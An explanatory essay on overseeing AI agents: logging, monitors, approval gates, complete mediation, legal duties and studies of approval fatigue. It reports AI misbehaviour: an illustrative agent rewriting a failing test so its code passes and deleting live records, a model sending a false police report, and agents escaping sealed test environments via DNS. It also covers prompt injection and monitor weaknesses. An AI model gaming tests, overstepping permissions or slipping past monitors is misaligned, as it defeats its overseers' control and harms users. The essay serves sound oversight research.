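# Overseeing AI systems: every action or only the most important decisions

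## Actions, decisions and ways of watching them

An AI agent is an AI system that can act as well as answer. It can run a command on a computer, send an email or change a file, then look at the result and pick its next step, whereas a chatbot only returns text for a person to use. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how people now use agents to write software, carry out business tasks and run personal errands. Oversight of agents is how people learn what an agent has done or is about to do, and how they stop or correct it. Agents act too often for anyone to read everything they do, so whoever runs them has to choose whether to oversee every action or only the decisions with the most at stake.

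There is no generally agreed definition of an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. A tool is software the model can use, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Gardhouse and colleagues include the level of supervision in their definition, in which agents pursue complex goals "with only limited human oversight". In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent as software that contains one or more AI models and takes actions within some environment. They treat how far it acts without its user as a separate choice made by the developer, so the same agent, with the same model and tools, can stop for permission at every step or at none. Their definition is more useful for thinking about oversight because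 it leaves the amount of oversight open.

An action is a single step by which an AI system affects something outside itself, such as running a command, sending a message or changing a file. Looking something up also counts if the system has to run a command to do it.

### A coding task in ten actions

An invented case shows how actions differ from decisions. An online shop sends some customers their receipt twice. A developer asks a coding agent to find the cause, fix it, and put the new code on the live site once the tests pass. A test is a short program that checks whether the code still does what it should. The agent then takes ten actions.

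| Action | What the agent does | What the action settles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches the code for the part that sends receipts | Nothing; it carries out the request |
| 2 | Opens that file | Nothing |
| 3 | Looks in the live order database and finds that a double click on the "buy" button stores the order twice | Nothing |
| 4 | Rewrites the order page so that a second click has no effect | Decision: cure the double order, instead of only holding back the second email |
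| 5 | Runs the tests, one of which fails | Nothing |
| 6 | Opens the failing test | Nothing |
| 7 | Changes the test so that it passes | Decision: treat the test as wrong and the new code as right |
| 8 | Runs the tests again, and all pass | Nothing |
| 9 | Deletes the duplicate orders from the live database | Decision: which records the shop keeps |
| 10 | Puts the new code on the live site | Nothing; the developer had settled this beforehand |

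A decision is a choice between options that settles an outcome. Three of the ten actions are decisions, though not the three that seem most obvious. Customers first receive the new code at action 10, but before the agent did anything, the developer had already chosen to release the code if the tests passed. Action 7, a small edit to a file that customers never see, then changed how much passing the tests proved.

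A decision can also consist of many actions. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a real case in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine for a month. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked. No single sale mattered much, but by the end of the month the machine had lost money. Oversight that reviews one action at a time struggles with such cases. Anthropic acknowledges this limit in its own method, which rates each tool use in isolation and cannot show how actions add up over time.

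A decision is high-stakes if its possible harm is large or hard to reverse, judged by a criterion set in advance. Action 9 would meet most such criteria, because some of the "duplicates" may have come from customers who wanted two of the same thing, and without a backup the shop can no longer tell which.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Each user instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. The study also covers who made the decisions in each session. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (the goal, the general approach and when the work is finished) and 20% of the execution decisions (such as which files to edit and which commands to run).

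That division, in which people decide what to do and the AI decides how, is only slightly reassuring. In the shop's case, deleting the orders counts as execution because it is a matter of which command to run, yet it is the most serious thing that happens in the whole task. The figures are also limited because an AI model made the attributions by reading the transcripts, and because the study leaves out agents that run without a person in the conversation, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of use.

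### Four forms of oversight

The least demanding way to watch an agent is to keep a log of what it did. A log stops nothing by itself, but without one nobody can reconstruct what went wrong. At the highest of the five levels of autonomy that Feng and colleagues describe, the user is only an observer, with activity logs and an emergency off-switch.

In reading by a monitor, a program, usually itself an AI model, reviews what the agent did and flags what looks wrong. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses several such programs in sequence. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes of the model's internal activity, a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation, and a human response only at the end. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, when OpenAI uses its coding agent Codex internally,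 the reviewing model checks at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space. A turn is everything the agent does between receiving an instruction and handing control back. In the shop example, an end-of-turn check would begin after action 10, when the orders were already gone and the new code was live.

Human review is slower, and people mostly read what a monitor passes to them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in October 2026 that human review at Anthropic ran days behind events, as Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports. A person can also watch the agent work and interrupt it. Anthropic found that Claude Code users who have had around ten sessions interrupt it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%.

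An approval gate is a point at which an action waits until a person or a program permits it. Claude Code, by default, asks the user to approve each action. Other products ask less often. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that contacts its user, an "approver", only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs a signature for a consequential step. A program can also give the approval. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before an agent in its always-on line acts.

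Of these four, only the gate always comes before the action. A monitor that reads an action afterwards can only raise an alarm, but the same monitor acts as a gate if the action has to wait for its result. Delay usually prevents monitors from being used this way. OpenAI's monitor of March 2026 reviewed an agent's work within 30 minutes of its completion, and a shorter delay could eventually allow checks before the action, as IT Brief Australia explains. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* accordingly names blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate measures.

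Monitoring that comes after an action can still prevent harm, because many harms take an agent a long series of steps and an alarm partway through can stop the rest. In September 2026 an OpenAI model reached the live internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to seal off. Monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI also halts a flagged process if its staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Half an hour is fast enough for a break-in that takes a day, but too slow for a deleted table or a sent email, where one action completes the harm. A Claude model sent a false report to the police in Philadelphia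 on 18 July 2026, and a reviewer could only explain what had happened by the time Anthropic discovered it, which Diario TI dates to 28 September.

The law leans towards forms of oversight that come late. Under the European Union's AI Act, as Gardhouse and colleagues read it, organisations that use a high-risk system must observe it and suspend it when a risk arises, there must be automatic logs, and the provider must build in a stop button or something similar. These duties begin in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The three lawyers doubt that this suits agents, because a stop button depends on a person being able to follow the agent's behaviour in real time, and undoing the agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to, which an irreversible action may have destroyed.

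### A company with a million actions a day

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day and 10 of them are harmful. These numbers are invented, but the volume of actions is plausible. Diario TI reports that a trial monitor at Google DeepMind has gone through about a million tasks by coding agents, and a task usually contains many actions.

Suppose further that a person needs one minute to read an action and judge it. That is about right for coding work. Claude Code writes on average 2,400 words per turn and takes around ten actions in it, by Anthropic's count, so each action comes with some 240 words, a minute's reading at an ordinary pace. Then

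1,000,000 actions × 1 minute = 1,000,000 minutes ≈ 16,667 hours ≈ 2,080 working days of eight hours.

Reading that much every day would take about 2,080 people working full time, each checking 480 actions a day. If one action in every 100,000 were harmful, each reader would come across a harmful one about every 208 working days, and would have to recognise it after most of a year of harmless ones.

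Recording the same million actions costs little more than the storage. Having a monitor read them costs more but is still affordable. OpenAI says its continuous monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work, according to eWeek.

### "Watch everything" and "watch what matters"

People who want to watch everything argue that nobody knows beforehand which of the million actions are the ten that matter. A rule that exempts some actions relies on a guess about where harm will occur, and an agent trying to avoid notice, or an outsider who has taken control of it, has good reason to use the exempt actions. The shop's edited test is a mild example, since a reviewer who looked only at changes to the database would have missed it. Computer security has a similarly strict rule, complete mediation, which requires a permission check for every access to every object. On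 this view, oversight should cover every action by default and any omission should be justified, even though reading a million actions will also produce false alarms that somebody has to deal with.

The case for reviewing only the most important decisions is that human attention is limited and most actions can do little damage or are easy to undo. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of a sample of 998,481 tool uses by agents built on Claude appeared irreversible, though Claude itself did the rating. The same share of the company's million daily actions would be 8,000, which 17 people could read at a minute each. Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction and might not make anything safer, and that it matters most that people can step in when necessary. Reviewing only the irreversible actions is worthwhile only if they include most of the ten harmful actions,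 and Feng and colleagues warn that an agent may not reliably know which of its actions are consequential.

Supporters of the two positions often have different forms of oversight in mind. It is reasonable to have software record or monitor every action, because it works at machine speed, but it makes little sense to have 2,080 people read them all. The advice to oversee only what matters is mostly about human attention and about gates that hold up work. One person can therefore want both, and the developers do. In the study where it rejects compulsory approval of every action, Anthropic also asks developers to invest in monitoring agents after release. OpenAI has monitors on all internal Codex traffic, according to The Tribune, and promises users of its always-on agents to "keep important decisions in your hands". The company in the example could record all 1,000,000 actions, have a monitor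 read all of them, hold 8,000 at a gate and give its staff whatever the monitor flags.

The two sides only really disagree once they are talking about the same form of watching. They can then disagree about whether a monitor may skip a workload (one kind of use with its own set-up, such as staff coding or a safety test) because it seems harmless, whether a program should check every action before it happens and slow all of them down, and whether reading by a monitor is enough to count as watching. If the monitor reads the shop's action 7, classifies it as routine maintenance and flags nothing, the company has covered every action, but no person has seen the one that let the new code through.

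## What it would mean to cover every action

Coverage is the share of actions, out of a stated total, that a stated form of oversight reaches. The company whose monitor read the edited test and passed it could truthfully claim 100% coverage, but so could a company that logs every action and reads none of them. The figure therefore means nothing unless the company also states which actions it counts, what form of oversight it uses and when it checks them.

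### One company, four percentages

Suppose the company whose agents perform 1,000,000 actions a day logs them all but runs a monitor only on staff coding, which accounts for 250,000 of them. Its security staff read 100 actions a day, which takes a little under two hours at a minute each.

| Form of oversight | Actions reached per day | Coverage | Moment of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1,000,000 | 100% | None; the log only records |
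| Monitor | 250,000 | 25% | At the end of each turn |
| Reading by people | 100 | 0.01% | The next day |
| Approval gate | 0 | 0% | Before the action |

All four percentages are correct, but each depends on the total used. If the company counts only staff coding, the monitor's coverage is 100%. The company could also count tasks. If its million actions make up 100,000 tasks of ten actions each, a monitor that reads only the last action of every task covers 100% of the tasks but only 10% of the actions. In the online shop's case, that monitor would have read the release of the new code and missed the edited test and the deleted orders.

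The total may also be wrong. If one department has set up an agent that nobody else knows about, and it takes another 250,000 actions a day, the log covers 80% of what the company's agents do and the monitor covers 20%. The company could not discover this from its own figures.

According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, OpenAI defines its monitoring coverage by class of model. It monitors every training run, test and tool-using set-up of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, but only most workloads of some weaker models. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) instead defines coverage by where models are used. It proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI developers and test several claims about monitoring, including that monitors run in all internal deployment contexts. By this measure, a small workload counts as much as a huge one. The paper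 lists separately the claims that the monitors would detect a rogue deployment and that they can be trusted, since neither follows from coverage.

### The reference monitor

The idea of checking everything comes from when people first shared computers. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to work on the same machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's conclusions on how to do this safely. Existing defences kept outsiders away from the computer, but the panel assumed a malicious user who was authorised to use it and could write programs. The defence therefore had to sit inside the machine, between each program and whatever it tried to use.

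Anderson calls this defence a reference monitor. It checks every reference, meaning every attempt by a program to use another program, some data or a device, against a list of what the user may do. The list works like a table with users and programs as rows, files and devices as columns, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Despite its name, a reference monitor is closer to an approval gate than to the AI monitors of 2026, because it allows or blocks each action before it happens.

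Anderson required that the mechanism be tamper-proof, that every reference go through it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely. He treated any programs allowed to skip the check as part of the security apparatus, so they also had to be tamper-proof and fully testable.

His example of failure was a commercial computer, the HIS 635, running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read input or produce output, the program had to call on the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so some memory references went unchecked. Treating the operating system itself as the checking mechanism would not have solved the problem, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to test completely, and several teams of test attackers had already broken through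 it.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder turned the requirement that nothing escape the check into a general rule called complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." It was one of eight design principles they offered because nobody had a method for building large systems without flaws (*Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*). Another was least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the permissions the job needs.

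### Permission is easier to check than harm

Complete mediation is a realistic goal for permissions because a permission check looks up a yes or no that somebody has already put on a list. The same request gets the same answer until somebody changes the list. A small program can do the checking, and its designers can make every request go through it by leaving no other route to the files.

No such list exists for harm. Whether an action is harmful depends on what the user wanted, what the agent did earlier and what happens next. When the shop's agent edited the failing test, a permission check would have allowed the edit, because the agent may change files in that folder. Whether it should have changed this one depends on whether the test was wrong, and a reviewer must understand how the shop's order page works to know that.

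*Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission forum (Sirkkavaara, 2026), gives a shorter example, in which an agent has permission to read, export and delete data. Each action is harmless by itself, but in sequence they are a standard pattern of data theft. A permission check on every action would correctly allow all three. Remy Wehrung, replying to the post, argues that the mistake was made earlier, by whoever granted the three permissions together. That is a good reason to examine permissions before an agent starts work, but the problem remains because many legitimate jobs need dangerous combinations. The shop's agent had to read the order database to find the fault, and its access to the same database let it delete the orders.

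An AI model that judges harm is a poor fit for Anderson's requirements. A company can route every action through it, but nobody can test it completely, because it consists of billions of numbers and accepts any text. GCOS III was too large to test completely at 300,000 instructions. The model is also open to a kind of tampering that a permission check avoids, because it has to read what the agent wrote, and the agent may have written something that misleads it.

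### Four premises

The argument for covering every action has three premises: harm can arise in any action, and nobody can tell in advance which one; machines can now read everything; and nobody can later reconstruct an action that wasn't recorded.

The premise that any action can cause harm is nearly true of an agent with broad permissions. Changing a test file can cause harm, and so can prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions contained in text it reads, such as a web page. Sirkkavaara points out that an agent that passed every test before release can still be led in this way to delete everything on a machine. But an agent can only damage what it can reach, and hardly any action can hurt anyone on a throwaway computer with no network connection and no real data. The premise therefore becomes weaker as a company applies least privilege more strictly. Some harm, such as the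 losses of Claude's vending machine, also doesn't come from any single action, so even checking every action could miss it.

Some risks can be predicted from the type of action alone. Deleting records from a live database, for example, is riskier than opening a file. But a company that exempts a whole type of action from oversight may misjudge how risky that type is. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a sealed test environment and ran code on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Diario TI reports that the incident began in internal cybersecurity tests, where OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour.

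Wehrung and Sirkkavaara argue the same point using banks as their example. Wehrung says that nobody regulates a bank by reviewing every keystroke of its employees. Sirkkavaara answers that banks do score every transaction by machine and send a small fraction to people. Sirkkavaara has the stronger argument in one respect, because picking out the suspicious transactions means looking at all of them. But someone first had to decide that banks should score transactions rather than keystrokes, and that decision was already a selection.

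Machines can read the full record of an AI system's actions, however large. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October 2026 that AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models in test environments because there is too much data for people to review, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). His testimony is good evidence of what companies do, but it provides no evidence that the monitors understand what they read.

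The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it works as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used the institute's pre-release tests of frontier models to track the properties that monitoring depends on. They found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected. Automated monitors may therefore continue to check every action while detecting fewer of the harmful ones.

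The claim that nobody can reconstruct an unrecorded action has the best support of the four. An investigator can often reproduce a fault in ordinary software by running the program again on the same input. Incidents involving AI systems are hard to reproduce because the system may produce a different output under similar conditions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that this was among the problems raised at a workshop held by NIST, the US standards institute. The recipient of an agent's email still has it, and a database may keep its own log, but neither shows what the agent had read just before or what it had tried first. CyberScoop reports that many researchers at AI companies think it possible that hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments happened over the summer of 2026. Such a rough estimate suggests that the companies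 lack the records to count them.

These premises support different forms of oversight. The difficulty of reconstructing what a system did alone justifies recording every action. Having a monitor read every action depends on the other premises, and is useful only to the extent that the monitor understands what it reads. Making every action wait for permission depends on the further premise that a single action, such as sending an email, can complete the harm.

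### Cost, delay, privacy and the agents nobody listed

Cost is a weak objection to recording every action. At 240 words an action, the company's agents write about 1.5 gigabytes of text a day, or 550 gigabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary disk. The files and web pages the agents read would add more, but a company that can pay for a million actions a day can afford to store even a hundred times as much, 55 terabytes a year.

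Reading every action is expensive, so developers limit how closely the monitor reads. In OpenAI's sequence of monitors, the cheap first stage passes on whatever it flags plus a random 5% of the rest, according to NDTV Profit. Suppose the first stage flags 2% of the company's million actions. The second stage then gets 20,000 flagged actions and 49,000 random ones, so every action gets a quick look and 6.9% get a more careful one. OpenAI sends its most advanced training runs and its internal Codex traffic straight to the more careful reviewer.

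Delay matters only when the check comes before the action. A monitor that needed three seconds per action would add half a minute to a turn of ten actions and five minutes to a turn of a hundred. A person's approval takes longer than that per action, but a permission check takes a tiny fraction of the time, which is one more reason complete mediation suits permissions. OpenAI's reviewer avoids the wait by running at the end of the turn, but because a turn can be long, the company is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

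The privacy objection is harder to answer because it applies most strongly to recording, the form of coverage with the best arguments for it. An agent's log holds whatever people gave the agent to work with, such as customers' names, private emails and unfinished drafts. For staff who use a coding agent all day, the log is also a minute-by-minute account of their work. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that companies supplying agents have to satisfy both the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, and that the questions and orders passing through a customer-service agent contain personal data. A log of everything, kept in case something goes wrong, is hard to reconcile with the GDPR's duty of data minimisation, under which an organisation collects no more personal data than its purpose needs.

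A company can reduce the conflict by letting a program read the log while people see only what it flags, and by deleting entries after a fixed time. But staff may object to a program reading their work as much as to a manager reading it, and a short retention period destroys evidence. Anthropic learned of the false police report in Philadelphia 72 days after Claude had sent it, so if log entries had been deleted after 30 days, the record of it would already have been gone.

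Covering every action also requires a list of every agent and everything it can do. Nannini and colleagues consider a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons to be the provider's most basic task under EU law, ahead of working out what kind of system it is. But inventories go out of date, and they miss agents that departments set up without telling anyone.

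In May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, issued guidance jointly with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to TechInformed's summary, it advises organisations to keep a registry of trusted agents and deny access to any agent not on it. Organisations then don't have to search for unlisted agents, because those agents can't get access. This applies complete mediation to the list itself, and it works as long as agents use their own credentials. An employee who runs an agent under her own login bypasses the check, because other systems treat the agent's actions as hers.

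### What the law and the agencies ask for

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to automatically log events relevant to risk, which covers less than every action. It also leaves out many agents. Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that ranks job applicants as high-risk but list coding agents with lighter duties, so a coding agent could delete the shop's orders without Article 12 applying. Even for a high-risk agent, it is unclear whether each tool use counts as an event. In early 2026, the European standard meant to spell out the logging duty was still a confidential draft, and the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance on agents.

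Article 14 requires effective human oversight while a high-risk system is in use. Sirkkavaara argues that, for an agent, this can only mean oversight of individual actions, since checking the model before release can't show which sequence of tools it will use afterwards. He wants the system to permit each consequential action, refuse it or pass it to a person, and to record the reason. It should also report the uncertainty in its risk score, because a risk of 0.4 that could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.85 calls for more caution than one between 0.35 and 0.45. Each log entry would include a fingerprint computed from the previous entry, so altering or removing an entry would break the chain.

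This is one man's reading, and he has an interest in it because he promotes Vaara, a free tool that does much of what he describes. He concedes that the Act prescribes no technical design. The word "consequential" also matters, because under his proposal a machine scores every action but a person is brought in only for the riskiest ones, which falls short of human oversight of every action.

In the United States, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The document calls such systems "super intelligence", the US government's preferred term. One recommendation, which is close to Anderson's design, is that where possible an agent should be able to reach only the network addresses on a strict list, and any network access it needs should pass through a monitored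 gateway. Every outgoing connection has to cross the gateway, so a company can cover all of them without finding each agent's traffic separately. The gateway does not cover actions inside the agent's own machine, such as an edit to a test file.

Covering every action also requires that the system have no other way out. Diario TI reports that the OpenAI model that reached the internet in September 2026 did so through DNS, the service that looks up the numerical address behind a website's name. A sealed environment may block web traffic but still allow these lookups. Anderson knew a similar fault from GCOS III, where programs escaped the memory check whenever they called on the operating system. The three agencies advise developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in a system's set-up.

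National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the practices for monitoring agents and keeping evidence. Developers should monitor the model, the software around it, the computer it runs on and the network. They should deny the agent access to the monitors and logs, treat its output as a possible attack on the monitor, and keep enough records to reconstruct what it did. For incident investigations, those records should include actions that a safeguard blocked, because they show what the agent was trying to do.

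This advice reflects two of Anderson's demands, that nobody can tamper with the mechanism and that nothing can bypass it. It leaves out his demand that the mechanism be small enough to test completely, which an AI monitor could not meet. The agencies instead recommend red-teaming the monitors, which means having people or AI systems attack them to find weaknesses. The Air Force used such teams in 1972, but Anderson wrote that when a team failed to break in, all anyone could say was that the security of the system was unknown.

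## What happens when people must approve every action

In the strictest form of full coverage, every action waits until a person approves it. Claude Code came close to this until August 2026, when Anthropic switched new sessions on most paid plans to automatic review. Until then, it asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file, but not before harmless steps such as opening a file. Much of the evidence on how people handle such requests therefore comes from its users. In the online shop's case, the developer would have received about seven requests for the agent's ten actions. The request to delete the duplicate orders would have come sixth, after five that were easy to approve.

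### Vigilance, habit and trust

Approving every action is a dull job in which something important rarely happens, and people do such jobs badly. Their attention drops when nothing goes wrong for a long time. Clicking "approve" also becomes a habit, because it lets the work continue and almost never has a bad result. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) connect the problem to decades of research on automation. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, overseers are expected to stay alert to it. A permission request encourages this bias because the agent has already chosen the command and the person only has to agree. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data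 & Society that draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh point out that an agent that nearly always works correctly can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its users grow complacent.

Users may also lose the ability to judge what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues draw on an irony of automation that Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operator practices and knows about what it is doing, so people are least prepared to step in when it matters most. A developer who has not worked on the shop's order page for a year will find it hard to tell whether the failing test was wrong. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop, because developers can use people's responses to train later models, and careless approvals would then train those models badly. Their position paper presents no new data, and some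 of the studies it relies on concern chatbots rather than agents. It gives good reasons to expect people to get worse at reviewing actions, but it does not measure how quickly this happens.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they deal with permission requests. They interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher, because people were describing their own behavior. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Still, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain administrator rights, so they may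 be shifting some of their attention from routine requests to riskier ones.

Usage data fit this picture. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But a high acceptance rate does not by itself show carelessness. If one action in 100,000 is harmful, as at the company with a million actions a day, a perfect reviewer would accept 99.999% of requests. Anthropic contrasts the 97% with users' response to whole plans that Claude presents before starting, which they reject 39% of the time. This shows that users read the plans, but they may reject one simply because they prefer another approach.

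Users' settings are better evidence of how they feel about approval requests. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Anyone who wants a person to approve every action therefore has to stop that person from turning the requests off.

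In Anthropic's February study of agent autonomy, more experienced users showed the same drift. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. The data don't show whether the rise in automatic approval came from growing trust or growing fatigue. Part of it may also have come from people who always wanted automatic approval but took a while to change the default setting, which was manual approval.

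Anthropic found a related pattern among agents that other companies build on Claude. A person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. The true shares are probably lower, because Claude made these ratings and sometimes rated actions as having human involvement when they had none.

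### What people catch

Acceptance rates cannot show whether people notice dangerous requests, so researchers have to plant some. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. At the company with ten harmful actions a day, reviewers who refused at the average tester's rate would stop one or two of them.

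Anthropic also gave the commands to its classifier, an AI model that reviews actions in the user's place. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89.0%. People refused six commands that the classifier would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

The testers had less reason to be careful than most users, because they worked in a test environment rather than on their own code and a wrong click could not harm them. Someone responsible for a live order database would probably read more closely. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which makes them easier for a classifier to catch. When Anthropic tried an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what Anthropic's employees wanted, it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier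 detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not give permission to overwrite the project's history.

People did better in a shorter test with more problems to find. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, a second left the review to an AI model, and a third set standing rules in advance. Yan's figures imply that people who approved each action blocked about 60% of the overreaching ones, compared with about 54% for the model and 40% for the standing rules. The gap between the first two could easily be due to chance, but the test doesn't support the idea that a model is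 far better than a person.

The third group's results are also evidence against trying to fix approval fatigue just by asking people less often. Standing rules cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11 per person, yet more overreaching actions went through. Most people had chosen "ask me" rather than "allow" or "never" for their rules, and they then said yes when asked. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran.

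### A single request shows too little

A person who reads every request closely can still approve a harmful action, because the request may leave out the steps that make it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note then lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. When the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor, the recipient is correct, the user has allowed the agent to send files, and the file's name is ordinary. To notice the problem, the reviewer would need to know what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

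Hossain and colleagues tested how much a better request would help people reject unsafe actions. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and divided the volunteers among four versions of the approval screen. People approved 55.0% of the unsafe actions with an ordinary request and 43.3% when the screen added the exact details of the command. They approved 32.5% when it also showed the user's original restriction and a complete log of earlier steps. The fourth version combined the same facts as the third into one statement of the steps' combined effect, and people approved 24.2%.

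Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from the combined statement is uncertain, since the 95% interval runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. People also took longer to decide with the fourth version (a median of 33.2 seconds, compared with 16.3 for an ordinary request) and refused more legitimate actions (14.2% instead of 8.3%). A typical turn in Claude Code lasts around 45 seconds, according to Anthropic's February figures, so two decisions at that pace would take longer than the turn.

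| Test | Harmful requests each person saw | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, paid testers | 1, sometimes after 50 or more ordinary ones | 13.6% |
| Yan, approval of each action | 7 of 18 | About 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary request | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, combined statement | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

The people and tasks in these tests differ too much for a direct comparison. But in two of them, harmful requests were far more common than they would be at work, which should have kept people alert. Even with the best screen, people still approved about a quarter of the harmful requests.

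### The argument against compulsory approval

Anthropic objects to compulsory approval because of how experienced users behave. These users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often, so Anthropic concludes that they still supervise, but in a different way. It adds that approval becomes less practical as tasks get longer. A law requiring people to approve every action would then force everyone to use a method that experienced users abandon.

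In a later post on trustworthy agents, Anthropic offers the alternative of having users approve the whole plan, because that is where they most want to exercise judgment. The shop's developer could have approved a plan to stop double orders and clean up the database. Whether she would have noticed the danger to genuine repeat orders depends on how detailed the plan was.

Anthropic's argument is weakest where it infers what is safe from what experienced users do. The February study did not measure whether their sessions caused less harm, and the reasons for interrupting suggest that users seldom interrupted for safety. In 32% of interruptions, users wanted to supply missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The five most common reasons that Anthropic lists account for about two thirds of interruptions, and preventing a dangerous action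 is not among them. Experienced users who interrupt more may simply be better at steering the work.

In August, Anthropic reported on sessions that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded them and found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. The comparison cannot show that automatic review prevented harm, because users chose which mode to use. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, so riskier work may have been more common under manual approval.

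Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because it sells the use of its models and an agent that works for hours can do more paid work than one that keeps waiting for approval. In its August announcement, Anthropic makes a business case alongside the safety case, reporting that business customers who use automatic review complete about 25% more code changes. Competitors have a similar interest. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, reports that its automatic reviewer blocks around 4% of the actions it examines and that only about 7% of chats lead to an interruption.

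This interest is a reason to look for outside evidence, and so far more exists about people than about the classifiers meant to replace them. Yan's experiment and the survey by Salerno and colleagues both support the claim that people approve too much. For the classifier, Anthropic cites an outside company's test in which none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude through hidden instructions succeeded while automatic review was on. Willison (2026), a software developer who had predicted a security disaster with coding agents, wrote that he would like more independent confirmation. The test is also weak evidence about the reviewer, because the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks when automatic review was off, and only 0.09% succeeded.

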